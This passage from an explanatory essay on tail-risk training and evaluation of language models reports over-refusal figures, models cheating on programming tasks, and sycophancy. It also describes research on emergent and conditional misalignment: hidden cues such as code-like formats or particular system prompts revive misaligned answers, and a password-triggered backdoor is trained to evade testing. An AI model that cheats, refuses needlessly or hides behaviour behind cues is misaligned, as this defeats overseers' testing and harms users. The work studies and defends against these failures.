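which is lowest at $q = 0.1$. Training on the average therefore teaches the model the true probability. A model whose forecasts match the observed frequencies is *calibrated*.

Now train on the worst 20% of cases. For any forecast below 50%, the cases in which the event happens have the larger loss, so all of them are in the tail. They are 10% of all cases and fill half of it. Cases without the event fill the other half, and the CVaR is

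$$-0.5\ln q - 0.5\ln(1-q).$$

The CVaR falls as $q$ rises to 0.5. Above 0.5, the cases where the event doesn't happen have the larger loss and fill the whole tail, so the CVaR rises. The forecast that minimizes CVaR is therefore 50%, five times the true probability. In the dual reading of CVaR, the opponent has made the event five times as common.

| Forecast | Average log loss | CVaR, worst 20% |
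|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.33 | 1.20 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The distortion depends on the tail fraction. With a tail fraction of 50%, the model would learn to forecast 20% for an event whose true probability is 10%, and someone who knew about the training could halve the forecast to correct it. With a tail fraction of 20%, and the tail taken separately for each kind of case, the best forecast is 50% for any event whose true probability is between 10% and 90%, so nobody can recover the true probability from it. A developer who needs accurate probabilities should train the model's forecasts on the average, even if the evaluation judges the resulting decisions by their worst outcomes.

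### What tail training costs in practice

RA-RLHF, a method from 2024, applies CVaR to RLHF. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) motivates the method by pointing out that a limit on average toxicity lets very good answers make up for very bad ones. The method ranks the sampled answers by reward and updates the model on the worst of them. Early in training it uses all the data, so that the model learns to do its task well as well as to avoid toxic text. The paper reports that the resulting models did better than ordinary RLHF over all prompts, which would mean that the tail improved without making the average worse.

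Liu and colleagues later tested RA-RLHF on Pythia 70M, a very small language model. They trained separate versions on different shares of the answers, from the worst 10% to the worst 90%. Training on the worst 90% is close to ordinary training on the average. The table shows the mean score over the worst 20% of answers and over the worst 80%.

| Test | Answers scored | Trained on worst 10% | Trained on worst 90% |
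|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness (higher is better) | Worst 20% | 8.48 | 5.57 |
| | Worst 80% | 9.14 | 8.74 |
| Positive film reviews (higher is better) | Worst 20% | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| | Worst 80% | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Toxicity (lower is better) | Worst 20% | 0.105 | 0.292 |
| | Worst 80% | 0.086 | 0.094 |

Only the film reviews show the expected trade-off, a gain of 0.37 in the tail and a loss of 0.10 near the average. The loss is uncertain because review scores had a standard deviation of about 0.25 across five training runs.

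On harmlessness and toxicity, the version trained on the worst 10% did better on both measures. This is odd, since a model trained on the worst 90% should do well on the worst 80%. Training on exactly the worst 80% gave a harmlessness score of 9.21, so the 90% version had probably converged to a poor solution. The version trained on the worst 10% scored only 0.07 below 9.21. The training also included a KL penalty that the test scores leave out, so even perfect training might not have produced the highest scores.

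Liu and colleagues' new method trains one model that takes the tail fraction as an input, so a developer can choose a small fraction for medical advice and a large one for fiction without retraining. On harmlessness, this model scored 8.54 on the worst 20% and 9.19 on the worst 80%, within 0.04 of models trained separately for each fraction. It needed about 1% more parameters and 8% more training time. But the smallest tail fraction used in training was 10%, far too large to isolate a failure like Model B's. Liu and colleagues don't offer a rule for choosing the fraction, but they recommend restricting it to a tested range in high-stakes uses because someone could raise it to make the model less careful.

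These tests can't detect over-refusal, since a polite refusal is neither harmful nor toxic. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment*, provide some indirect evidence. They train a model first to be helpful and then to be safe, with a tail measure in both stages, and compare it with SACPO, a similar two-stage method that uses averages. One of their tests is R-Judge, a set of 569 conversations with several turns. It measures how many unsafe cases a model detects and how many safe cases it correctly leaves alone. The following results are for Llama 3 8B on cases that involve injection attacks:

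| Training | Unsafe cases detected | Safe cases left alone |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 64% | 40% |
| SACPO | 83% | 23% |
| Stepwise, entropic measure | 91% | 31% |
| Stepwise, CVaR | 81% | 49% |

Training on averages made the model better at detecting unsafe cases but much more prone to false alarms. In this test, tail training with CVaR detected almost as many unsafe cases and reduced false alarms from 77% to 51% of safe cases, though that is still about half. These were false alarms about conversations, which are different from refusals of a user's own request.

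This method uses a *nested* tail measure, which it applies at each token rather than once to the finished answer. Nested measures are time consistent, but they can be far more cautious. Suppose an answer does harm, with a loss of 1, only if two steps in a row go wrong, and each goes wrong 10% of the time. Harm occurs in 1% of answers, so the CVaR of the finished answer over the worst 10% is 0.1. If CVaR is instead applied at each step, its value after a first mistake is 1, because the worst 10% of continuations all do harm. The worst 10% of first steps all lead to that point, so the nested CVaR from the start is also 1. An objective with a nested CVaR therefore isn't correct in general for an evaluation that takes the CVaR of whole answers.

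A method with "risk" in its name may guard against a risk other than harmful answers. Ra-DPO, a risk-aware version of DPO, applies its tail measure to the model's drift from its starting point, not to the harm its answers do. On AlpacaEval, a test of general quality, its two variants had length-adjusted win rates of 53.9% and 55.7%, against 44.7% for DPO. The matching variants of a token-level method without a tail measure had 53.0% and 52.2%, so much of the gain over DPO came from working token by token. The Ra-DPO paper warns that the method may not be fully effective against harmful content.

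### Adding failures to the training data

CVaR training can only give more weight to failures already in the data, whereas *adversarial training* searches for new ones. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) describes an early attempt, using a model that continues stories and a classifier meant to block any continuation in which someone gets hurt. The researchers trained the classifier, then looked for injuries it missed. The attacks came from people working unaided, people using software that helped them rewrite a text, and a program that paraphrased earlier attacks. The researchers added these examples to the training data and repeated the process. The classifier's performance on ordinary stories did not get worse.

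The ideal version of this method minimises the maximum loss over every text an attacker could find. In practice, if attacks make up a share $s$ of the training data, the objective is

$$(1-s)\,\bar{L}_{\text{ordinary}} + s\,\bar{L}_{\text{attacks}}.$$

This objective is an average over a prompt distribution that includes attackers. It is correct for the prevalence-weighted average if $s$ equals the attackers' real share of use and the training attacks resemble theirs. If attackers send 0.1% of prompts but make up 10% of the training data, the objective gives them about 100 times too much weight. That matters only if doing better on attacks means doing worse on ordinary prompts, and the classifier's steady performance on ordinary stories suggests that there was little such tradeoff. The training attacks also go out of date with each round of retraining.

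Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, apply the same principle to users' preferences. Their model is meant to adjust its answers to an instruction such as "80% harmless, 20% helpful". Earlier methods choose the mix of instructions before training. They found that balanced mixtures were enough to learn the trade-off between harmlessness and helpfulness, but that humour and helpfulness required more extreme ones. Their system therefore measures the reward for different mixtures during training and trains more on those where it performs worst. This took 8.95 GPU hours, about a tenth of the time needed to train a separate model for each preference.

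This objective is correct for the worst-served preferences but not for the average user. Like CVaR, it can waste effort on a combination that no model could serve well. Developers can also change the training prompts for other reasons. In inoculation prompting, for example, the prompts openly ask for the bad behaviour.

### Adjusting the model after training

If missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, then training a diagnostic model with a loss that weights pneumonia cases 99 times as heavily is correct for the severity-weighted average. However, *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) found that training with the weighted loss can still produce a worse model, even as measured by that same loss.

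They compared two procedures on chest X-rays and on standard sets of small photographs. One used the weights during training. The other trained on the ordinary log loss and applied the weights afterwards. If the ordinary model gives a probability $q$ of pneumonia, the best forecast under the weighted loss is

$$q^w = \frac{99\,q}{99\,q + (1-q)}.$$

Anyone can calculate this without retraining. The table gives the mean weighted loss over five runs (lower is better).

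| Class with the extra weight | Weights in training | Weights afterwards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4% |
| Infiltration (a shadow on the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1% |
| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27% |
| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15% |

In every case except infiltration, the worst run with weighting applied after training beat the best run with weighted training. The final diagnoses improved less than the forecasts. A score that weights correct diagnoses by importance rose from 0.292 to 0.309 for pneumonia, but it didn't change for an enlarged heart or infiltration.

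Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating two parts of training, learning to distinguish cases and setting the output for each. The weights are right for setting outputs but can weaken the learning. With a weight of 99, a patient with a 10% chance of pneumonia should get a forecast of 92%, and a patient with a 50% chance should get 99%. These forecasts are so close that the model gains little from learning to distinguish the patients. The effect reverses at very low probabilities, so weighted training might still work better where most cases are easy.

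This is evidence against building severity into the training loss, but not against using the severity-weighted average as an evaluation standard. It applies to CVaR only by analogy, because Autor and colleagues gave extra weight to a class of cases, not to the worst outcomes. The case for adjusting forecasts after training is even stronger with CVaR, because a developer can reverse the weighting of 99 with a formula but may be unable to recover the information lost in a CVaR-trained forecast of 50%.

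A chatbot's answers have no such formula. The nearest equivalent is to let the trained model write several answers and choose among them. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, collect several scores for each candidate, either from different people or from a reward model that reads reworded versions of the answer. They then choose the candidate with the highest value of

$$-\frac{1}{\gamma}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\gamma R}\big],$$

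where $R$ is the score. This is the entropic measure again, for scores instead of losses. Suppose four people rate one answer 9, 9, 9 and 1, and all four rate another answer 6.5. The disputed answer has the higher average, 7 against 6.5. With $\gamma = 1$, its entropic value is only 2.4, so the method chooses the other one. A variant first keeps every candidate whose value is close to the best and then picks the one with the least disagreement.

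In automatic tests with two open models, this variant earned an average reward 1.5% to 3.3% lower than choosing the answer with the highest average score, but reward varied 16% to 25% less between reworded versions. When people rated the chosen answers, however, the average rose from 7.56 to 8.08, and the average over the worst 10% of prompts rose from 6.73 to 7.62. On the 20% of prompts where people disagreed most, the worst-10% average rose from 6.10 to 7.60. The extra scoring slowed answers by at most about 3%.

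Aversion to risk can't fully explain these gains. The choice of answer for one prompt doesn't limit the choice for any other, so if the developer knew each answer's true average rating, picking the highest for every prompt would give the best possible score both on average and over the worst 10% of prompts. The cautious rule beat picking the answer with the highest estimated average on both measures, so some of those estimates must have been too high. An average of a few scores is least reliable when the scores vary widely, so a rule that avoids disputed answers also avoids many overrated ones. However, the ratings only measured people's satisfaction, and choosing among candidates can't prevent harm if every candidate is harmful.

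## Can a training fix pass on average and fail in the worst cases?

When developers find that training has made a model misbehave, they change the training and test the model again. If the new test looks clean, the misbehaviour may be gone, or it may remain only on prompts the test leaves out. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that three common fixes can leave a model that passes the test but still misbehaves on prompts outside it.

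*Emergent misalignment* occurs when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave in many other ways. In the original experiments, published in 2025, researchers trained GPT-4o on examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, although the training data contained only code. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) explains this in terms of personas. A model can act like many types of people, some of them careless or malicious, and narrow bad training can bring out one of these types everywhere. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* adds that models can learn to misbehave only in the narrow area, but that misbehaving generally is a more stable and efficient solution.

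Even in the original experiments, GPT-4o's misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks. *Conditional misalignment* is misaligned behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains certain cues. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that bad training shifts a model's general behaviour and also links bad behaviour to features of the training prompts. A fix can undo the general shift without removing those links.

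Their main test used eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and sampled 100 answers to each. GPT-4o rated the answers for alignment from 0 to 100, and coherent answers rated below 30 counted as misaligned.

### Adding harmless data

The simplest fix is to mix the bad data with a larger amount of harmless data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe and contained no fish. They then tested the model with ordinary questions and sea-themed versions of them. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, 4.3% to one who wanted to make money quickly in the maritime industry, and 1.4% to one planning a seafood dinner party. It gave none to the ordinary versions of these questions. GPT-4.1 gave some misaligned answers to ordinary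 questions as well as sea-themed ones.

A second experiment mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. The cue was a system prompt that told the model to write its answer inside a Python string.

| Model | Insecure code in training | Misaligned, no cue | Misaligned, code-like format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
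| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

For GPT-4o, cutting the insecure code from 90% to 20% of the data barely reduced misalignment when the cue was present, and some misalignment remained even at 5%. On a few questions, more insecure code produced fewer misaligned answers, which the average over the eight questions doesn't show. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same overall pattern. More selective mixing might work better. Dubiński and colleagues note that *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* found that the best defence was to mix in examples that an aligned model would be likely to write and a misaligned one would not, but they did not test this defence for hidden cues.

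Developers can also train on harmless data afterwards. After GPT-4o was trained on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 harmless conversations, it gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. Under the code-like format, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, or about ten out of 2,400 across three training runs. The original GPT-4o gave none, so the fix is incomplete, but it removed nearly all of the effect.

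More misalignment remained in a study with more realistic training. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) took models that had become misaligned from learning to cheat on programming tasks and trained them to behave well in chat. The misalignment disappeared on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the models acted as agents.

### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

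*Inoculation prompting* adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the bad behaviour. The model can then learn the behaviour as a way of following that instruction, which makes it less likely to become bad in general. The developer leaves the instruction out after training. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has started using it to train Claude.

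Dubiński and colleagues trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure-code examples, each preceded by "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The copies behaved well without a system prompt. They gave misaligned answers when the system prompt was the original instruction, but also when it was "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The truth-seeking prompt did not cause misaligned answers in the original GPT-4.1 or in a version trained on secure code.

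Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues later found the same pattern in a smaller model, Qwen2.5 7B (*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, 2026). After training with the malicious-assistant prompt on five sets of bad advice, the model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with an empty system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training prompt.

This fix can make the worst case worse. One dataset contains 90 harmless answers that match Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, among 3,000 ordinary examples. Models trained on it called themselves Hitler 31% of the time when a user asked their name in the format of those 90 examples. Dubiński and colleagues added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training, which reduced the rate to 1% or less in seven of ten models. But when they used that instruction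 as the system prompt, those seven models called themselves Hitler nearly every time. Models trained without the fix never did so under the same prompt. Even the system prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the persona back in many answers. When the training instruction was worded differently, only close paraphrases of it had this effect.

The training data also matters. The next experiment taught models to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, under a prompt that asked for them. *On-policy* data consists of answers that the model in training wrote itself. The table shows misaligned answers to the eight test questions when the training prompt was present:

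| Model | Trained on another model's answers | Trained on its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.1% | 15.1% |

Qwen looks like an exception, but a finer experiment suggests that the effect depends on how similar the training answers are to the model's own. Dubiński and colleagues collected wrong answers from five models and sorted them by how likely the model in training would have been to write them. The rate was 2.7% when Qwen trained on the likeliest answers and 15.8% when it trained on the fourth-likeliest. In two other tests, users asked GPT-4.1 for insecure code or bad security advice for teaching purposes. Training GPT-4.1 on its own answers reduced misalignment under the matching cue from 8.0% in one test and 11.6% in the other to 0% in both.

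Adding written reasoning to the training answers also helped DeepSeek, whose rate was 3.1%. When Dubiński and colleagues removed the reasoning from the same answers, the rate was 6.3%, so the reasoning itself roughly halved the rate. They also compare the 3.1% with the 18.4% above, but that figure comes from a different set of answers. The reasoning did not help Qwen, whose rate stayed at 17.0%. Anthropic's reinforcement learning uses both on-policy answers and reasoning, which may be why inoculation works better there, but Dubiński and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning.

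### One result, scored both ways

Take the GPT-4o model with 20% insecure code in its training data. Suppose that 0.1% of real prompts use the code-like format. This share is assumed, since nobody has measured it. Suppose also that the model fails on 22.3% of those prompts and on no others, and that each failure has a loss of 1. The average loss is

$$0.001 \times 0.223 = 0.000223,$$

or about 0.02% of answers. But the worst 0.1% of prompts fail 22.3% of the time. Like Model D, this model fails on only a few prompts, so we take the tail over prompts instead of single answers.

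Someone who averages can fairly call the fix a success. With the original rates of 20% on ordinary prompts and 65% on code-like ones, the average loss without the fix would be about 0.20, roughly 900 times the loss with it. The rate under the cue also fell by about two thirds. The comparison is rough because these figures come from different experiments, but someone who weights the worst cases would also choose the fixed model.

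The two evaluators would disagree about a rival fix that left a 0.1% failure rate on every prompt. Its average loss is more than four times the first model's, but its worst prompts are 223 times less likely to fail. A tail evaluator has good reason to prefer the rival, because people who always work in the code-like format would suffer all of the first model's failures, and an attacker who discovered the cue could add it to any request.

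If such users and attackers raised code-like prompts to 20% of use, the average loss would also rise, to about 0.045. But most people who write in that format want code, and the 22.3% comes from eight questions on topics such as boredom and gender roles, so the rate on ordinary coding requests could be quite different.

A tail measure on the standard test would also have missed the problem, because the test questions contain no cue. A random sample of real prompts is more likely to catch it. At the assumed share, 10,000 real prompts would include about ten in the code-like format, and 89% of such samples would show at least one failure. If the cue were much rarer, testers would have to add it deliberately, but Dubiński and colleagues doubt that anyone would guess it without knowing the bad training data.

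*Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* raises the same difficulty for research on the fixes. Inoculation prompting adds a prompt during training, so a test without that prompt differs from the training conditions. Good results may show only that the model has learned to behave differently when the prompt is absent.

### Finding and removing the cues

A prompt's wording does not reliably predict whether it will bring the behaviour back. Kwon and colleagues compared a model's internal activations just before it answers with its activations on the inoculated training examples. In Qwen2.5 7B, the rank correlation between this similarity and the misalignment rate was 0.89, against 0.67 for similarity of the prompts' text. In a second task, where the suppressed behaviour was writing in capital letters, the correlations were 0.90 and −0.24. A developer could use this measure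 to decide which prompts to test first, but it requires access to the model's activations and the training prompts, which most outsiders lack. Kwon and colleagues have not shown that the similarity causes the misbehaviour.

If the developer knows the cue, *consistency training* can weaken its effect. This method trains a model to respond the same way to two versions of a prompt. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied it to three open models that had learned dangerous sports advice with an inoculation prompt. They sampled 200 answers from each model without the prompt, when it behaved well, then trained the model to give those same answers with the prompt. This reduced the share of misaligned answers under the prompt from between 28.9% and 40.4%, depending on the model, to almost zero. The same amount of training on ordinary instructions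 helped much less, so extra training alone doesn't explain the result.

Gautam and colleagues then tried 17 other prompts, including paraphrases and indirect references to the behaviour. For the sports models, misalignment was at most 3% on all the paraphrases and indirect prompts. For models trained on bad medical or financial advice, it was at most 4% and 2% respectively, except on the strongest general request for malicious behaviour. An average over the 17 prompts would make this exception look small, but Gautam and colleagues call the repair "partial in the worst case". Each model gave 160 answers per prompt, so even a prompt with no failures could have a true failure rate of almost 2%. They also tested only cues they had planted themselves, and nobody can restore an unknown cue to train against it.

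Consistency training can strengthen a fault if the model shows it consistently. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tried seven versions of the method, including the one Gautam and colleagues used for this repair, on 108 models with deliberately induced faults. Most runs reduced emergent misalignment and cheating on tasks. But depending on the version, only 12% to 42% of runs reduced sycophancy, which here meant confirming a user's wrong arithmetic. A developer who uses the method to remove one cue should therefore test for other faults.

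Other researchers have tried to stop the cues from forming. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that adding self-report examples to inoculation prompting made misalignment spread less to related prompts in GPT-4.1. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word in the inoculation prompts, but every cue that resembled the training prompts still raised misalignment, and prompts that negated the instruction often did too.

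Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, got better results by leaving the inoculation prompt off some examples. In their data, 95% of examples showed a wanted and an unwanted behaviour together, and the other 5% were clean, showing only the wanted one. They repeated the clean examples until these made up a quarter of the training data, paired them with varied ordinary prompts, and used the inoculation prompt for the rest. In all six setups, the unwanted behaviour appeared less often under prompts that didn't ask for it than with standard inoculation. It still appeared more often than after training on clean data alone. The method also depends on identifying the clean examples correctly, because bad examples among them brought much of the unwanted behaviour back.

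Dymkiewicz and colleagues also tried the opposite of removing the cue, training models to show the unwanted behaviour mainly when the inoculation prompt contained a secret password, which a developer could filter out of incoming messages. Wrong or slightly altered passwords had much less effect. If the filter works, such a model could do well on any measure over the prompts that reach it, including the worst 1%. If the filter fails, anyone who has the leaked password and can set the system prompt can bring the behaviour back.
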